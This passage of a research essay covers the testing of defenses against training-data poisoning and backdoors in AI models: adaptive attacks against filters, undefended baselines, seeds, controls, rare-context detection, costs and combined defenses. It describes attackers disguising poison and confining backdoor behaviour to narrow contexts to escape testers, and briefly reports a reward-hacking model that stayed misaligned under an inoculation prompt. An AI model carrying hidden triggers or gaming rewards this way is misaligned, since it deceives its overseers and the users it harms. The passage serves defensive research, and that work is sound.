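A defended model's good behaviour is weak evidence that the defense works if an undefended model would have behaved just as well. For dilution, the undefended model should train on the poison together with ordinary web text, because some of the poisons Clarke and colleagues tested had no effect on their own. For post-training override, the team also has to measure the base model, because ordinary assistant training is the defense.

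The team should repeat the undefended measurement whenever the attacker changes the poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for a filter that removes poison from training data of paired images and text. The filter is not a poison-tolerant defense, but its test has the same structure. An attacker who knew exactly how the filter worked varied the wording of the poisoned text, altered the images to fit in better with similar examples, or did both. The researchers then trained models on each version with and without the filter. The table gives some of the results in percent, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

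| Attack and adaptation | Poison removed by the filter | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100 | 87 | 4 |
| BadCLIP++, altered images and four wordings | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| MP-Nav, original | 100 | 94 | 1 |
| MP-Nav, eight wordings | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100 | 26 | 2 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 13 | 34 | 16 |

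The adapted version of BadCLIP++ got 99% of its poison past the filter, but disguising the poison made the attack mostly ineffective, with a success rate of only 8% even when there was no filter. Judging the attack by the 99% alone would therefore overstate its threat. If the researchers had trained only filtered models, they could have overstated the filter's benefit instead, by crediting it with cutting the attack's success rate from 87% to 10%.

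The Text-Guided Backdoor became harder to find without losing strength. Without the filter, its success rate rose from 26% to 34%, although the runs varied so much that the rise may be chance. With the filter, it rose from 2% to 16%. The filter still roughly halved the new version's success rate, but comparing the 16% with the original 26% would underestimate the filter's effect.

A report on an adaptive test therefore needs two numbers for each version x of the poison: the attack success rate without the defense, A₀(x), and with it, A_D(x). The defense's effect on that version is

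A₀(x) − A_D(x),

while the attacker cares only about the largest A_D(x) among the versions within budget. If both numbers are close to the clean model's rate, the attacker has produced a bad poison and the test says almost nothing about the defense.

Weak adaptive attacks are easy to produce by accident. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes three attacks tailored to the defenses of a system that looks up building regulations in a collection of documents. None did better than the ordinary attack, even with the defenses switched off. One produced no poison for 40 of its 72 targets.

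### Rehearsals and fresh runs

The attacker would revise the poison on small models for a fixed number of rounds, perhaps five. The defenders would then train larger models on the final version with new random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its data. The evaluators would test these models with questions the attacker had not seen. Without new seeds and questions, the test might overlook that an attack works only with particular seeds or wordings. Testing the final poison on both sizes of model would also show how well an attack's strength on small models predicts its strength on larger ones.

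Several training runs are necessary because a poison near the minimum effective amount can work in one run and fail in the next. When Clarke and colleagues trained three models on the same mixture of 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the models' highest rates of German answers were 30%, 0% and 0%. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but an attacker with a small budget may often be near that minimum. If a poison works in a third of runs, a team that trains one defended model will miss it 67% of the time, compared with 30% for three models and 13% for five.

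### A test for each defense

The attacker should aim at the assumption on which the defense depends, and the comparison should isolate that assumption.

| Defense | Assumption under test | Attacker's choice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Poison rarely gets the trusted label, and untrusted poison does not affect trusted behaviour | Documents likely to get the trusted label | The same poison with 0%, 10% or 100% of it labelled as trusted |
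| Dilution | The good documents cover the attacker's context | A context they barely mention | Equal numbers of good documents, with and without that context |
| Post-training override | Later training also changes behaviour in contexts it leaves out | A context outside its prompts | Behaviour before and after, in that context and in one the training covers |

To test conditioning, the team should assign the labels itself in some runs, giving the trusted label to 0%, 10% or 100% of the poison. If the model misbehaves under the trusted label when none of the poison carried it, the behaviour has leaked across labels. The 10% and 100% runs show how much harm mislabelled documents do. The team should separately measure how often the attacker's documents receive the trusted label, to see where a real attack would fall between those points.

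The dilution comparison would show how much the defender loses by not knowing the context. If only the good documents that cover the context remove the behaviour, the method works but the defender has to guess what to write about. If neither set removes the behaviour, better guesses won't help. For post-training override, the team should test the model again after some harmless fine-tuning, in case the behaviour returns.

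### Controls

Training a model on clean data with the defense shows what the defense does when there is no poison, though this test is easy to leave out. TraceGuard, for example, removed between 5% and 20% of the data from collections that contained no poison.

Each defense also changes the training in ways unrelated to its supposed mechanism. Li and colleagues controlled for this by removing as many examples at random as the TraceGuard filter removed. After random removal, the BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 4% after TraceGuard, so the benefit came from which examples the filter removed. The equivalent control for conditioning is to shuffle the labels among documents. For dilution, it is to add the same amount of text on unrelated subjects, and for post-training override, it is to train for the same number of steps on conversations unrelated to the behaviour.

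The number of poisoned documents and their share of the data need separate tests. A team could put 250 poisoned documents into one billion tokens, 250 into two billion, and 500 into two billion. The first two have the same number of poisoned documents, and the first and third have the same share. But training on two billion tokens takes twice as many steps. Repeating the smaller dataset equalises the steps, but then the model sees each poisoned document twice as often. Doubling the batch size for the larger dataset avoids the repetition but may change what the model learns. With 500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues got no German answers in any run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples, and up to 30% with batches of 128. Running the comparison both ways would be safest. Clarke and colleagues controlled for training steps at the two ends of their dilution curve but not in between.

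The team should also try several kinds of clean data, since equal amounts can have opposite effects. In the experiment with handwritten digits, clean images of the digits that the attacker had poisoned made the trigger about six times as effective. The same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits reduced the error the trigger caused from 9.8% to 6.2%.

Finally, a defense can stop an attack by damaging the model. One rival to TraceGuard reduced an attacker's success rate by 21 percentage points but also reduced the model's ordinary performance by 59. TraceGuard reduced the same attack's success rate by 20 points and ordinary performance by half a point. Tice and colleagues found a loss of two to four points with alignment documents, which is much smaller than the rival's, but a team that added ten times as many documents to cover more contexts would have to measure the loss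 again.

### The average and the worst context

Suppose a defended model misbehaves 40% of the time in a context that makes up one prompt in 10,000, and never misbehaves anywhere else. Its average rate of bad behaviour is 0.0001 × 0.4, or 0.004%. The probability that a tester sees the behaviour at least once in 1,000 random prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.00004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. The tester would need about 75,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a product that receives a million prompts a day, the behaviour would appear about 40 times a day.

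A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 prompts can be fairly confident that the average failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. But the model could still misbehave every time in a context that makes up one prompt in 400, because that context alone would produce an average failure rate of only 0.25%.

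A tester who knew the context could try ten prompts from it and have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of seeing the behaviour at least once. The evaluators in the proposed experiment know the context, so they should report the rate in that context next to the average.

A real developer does not know which context triggers the bad behavior, so a second group of testers should search for it without being told. They might try 50 prompts in each of 200 contexts. If the model misbehaves 1% of the time in every context, about three contexts will show three or more bad answers (a rate of at least 6%) by chance. The testers should therefore use the first round only to pick suspicious contexts, then measure those again with new prompts.

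Sampling each prompt more times can reveal rare behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt produces a bad answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. They found that these extreme probabilities grow fairly regularly with the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

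Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will meet in use, and they studied attackers who do not adapt. The forecast may miss a poison tied to a narrow context, because prompts outside that context might give no sign of it. If the model behaves slightly worse as prompts get closer to the context, the method can use that trend, but an attacker who knows this would try to confine the bad behavior to the context itself.

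Another way to search is to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this to look for poison that affects a whole task, such as writing short verse. They give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and pick the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. They then search the fine-tuned model's answers to those tasks for recurring phrases that the base model never uses.

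The method depends on having a clean model for comparison and on the poisoned task being among the 141. If the poison were in the pretraining data, the base model would be poisoned too. Researchers could use the clean model from their own experiment, but a developer who did not know which documents were poisoned might have no such model. The search for recurring phrases would also miss a model that leaves figures out, since an omission adds no phrase, though the first stage might still pick out the task.

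### Paying for the experiment

Testing all three defenses from the start of pretraining would take six kinds of model: clean and poisoned versions with no defense, with conditioning and with dilution. Post-training override could use the undefended models. Three seeds of each kind would make 18 runs. At the 20,000 chip-hours per run that Tice and colleagues needed, these would take 360,000 chip-hours and cost about $630,000 at the price they paid, not counting any rehearsals.

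Late-stage training takes far less compute than training from the beginning. If compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the extra billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added after midtraining take about 36 chip-hours, and four billion tokens of example conversations take about 145 more. Training a hundred models this way would take roughly as much compute as training one from the beginning, so a team could run several seeds and many rounds of revision. Tice and colleagues have released their models and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, which another team could start from.

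The cheaper experiment would suit dilution and post-training override better than conditioning, because conditioning requires the model to learn what the labels mean, which takes time. For conditioning, a team could train smaller models with labels from the start. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a model like Gao and colleagues' (1.6 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens) would take about 7% as much compute as a full run by Tice and colleagues.

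Documents seen late in training also have more effect than early ones, so a late-stage test could exaggerate both the strength of poison that would normally be spread through pretraining and the benefit of late good documents. A few full runs would still be needed to check the most important results, with the poison placed where a real attacker could put it.

### Testing defenses together

Two defenses that work separately can conflict. For example, a developer might strip out the templates and tags that identify a document's source, as Clarke and colleagues propose, and then add source labels for conditioning. The labels would replace many irregular clues about the source with a single consistent one.

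The model might then learn the bad behaviour more strongly under the untrusted label than it would have without labels. This is harmless if only the label itself has that effect. But in the reward-hacking experiment by Clarke and colleagues, which combined an inoculation prompt with clean examples, the model was misaligned under the inoculation prompt and prompts like it. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have missed this and called the combination a success. A test of conditioning with dilution should therefore run the model under the trusted label, the untrusted label, no label, and text that resembles the untrusted label.

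The developer's own documents could cause a similar problem. If one model writes all the good documents in a recognisable style, the trained model might associate good behaviour with that style and behave differently without it. No experiment described here tests this, but a team could check by having several models write the documents.

Other combinations do help. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes two defenses for models that summarise text, one that looks for poisoned training examples and one that audits the finished model. When an attacker made the poisoned examples harder to distinguish by their influence on training, the first defense caught 74% of them instead of 90%, but the audit still identified every poisoned model. An audit leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot interfere with the other defense as a label might.

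Testing only the full combination can hide a weak part. In the test on building regulations, one layer of the full defense removed every planted passage before it reached the model, so this did not test the layer meant to protect answer generation. The researchers also ran the attacks against the generation layer alone, but only one of the three adaptive attacks had been designed to evade it. Similarly, if ordinary post-training removes a poison, that is little evidence of whether conditioning would have contained it.

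Three defenses make eight combinations, including none and all three. Suppose dilution alone leaves 40% of an attack's original effect, and post-training alone leaves 25%. If the two acted independently, together they would leave 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. A result well above 10% would suggest the same poison gets past both, and one above 25% would mean adding dilution had made post-training less effective. The attacker should revise the poison against each combination separately, because the best poison against dilution alone may not be the best against dilution followed by post-training.
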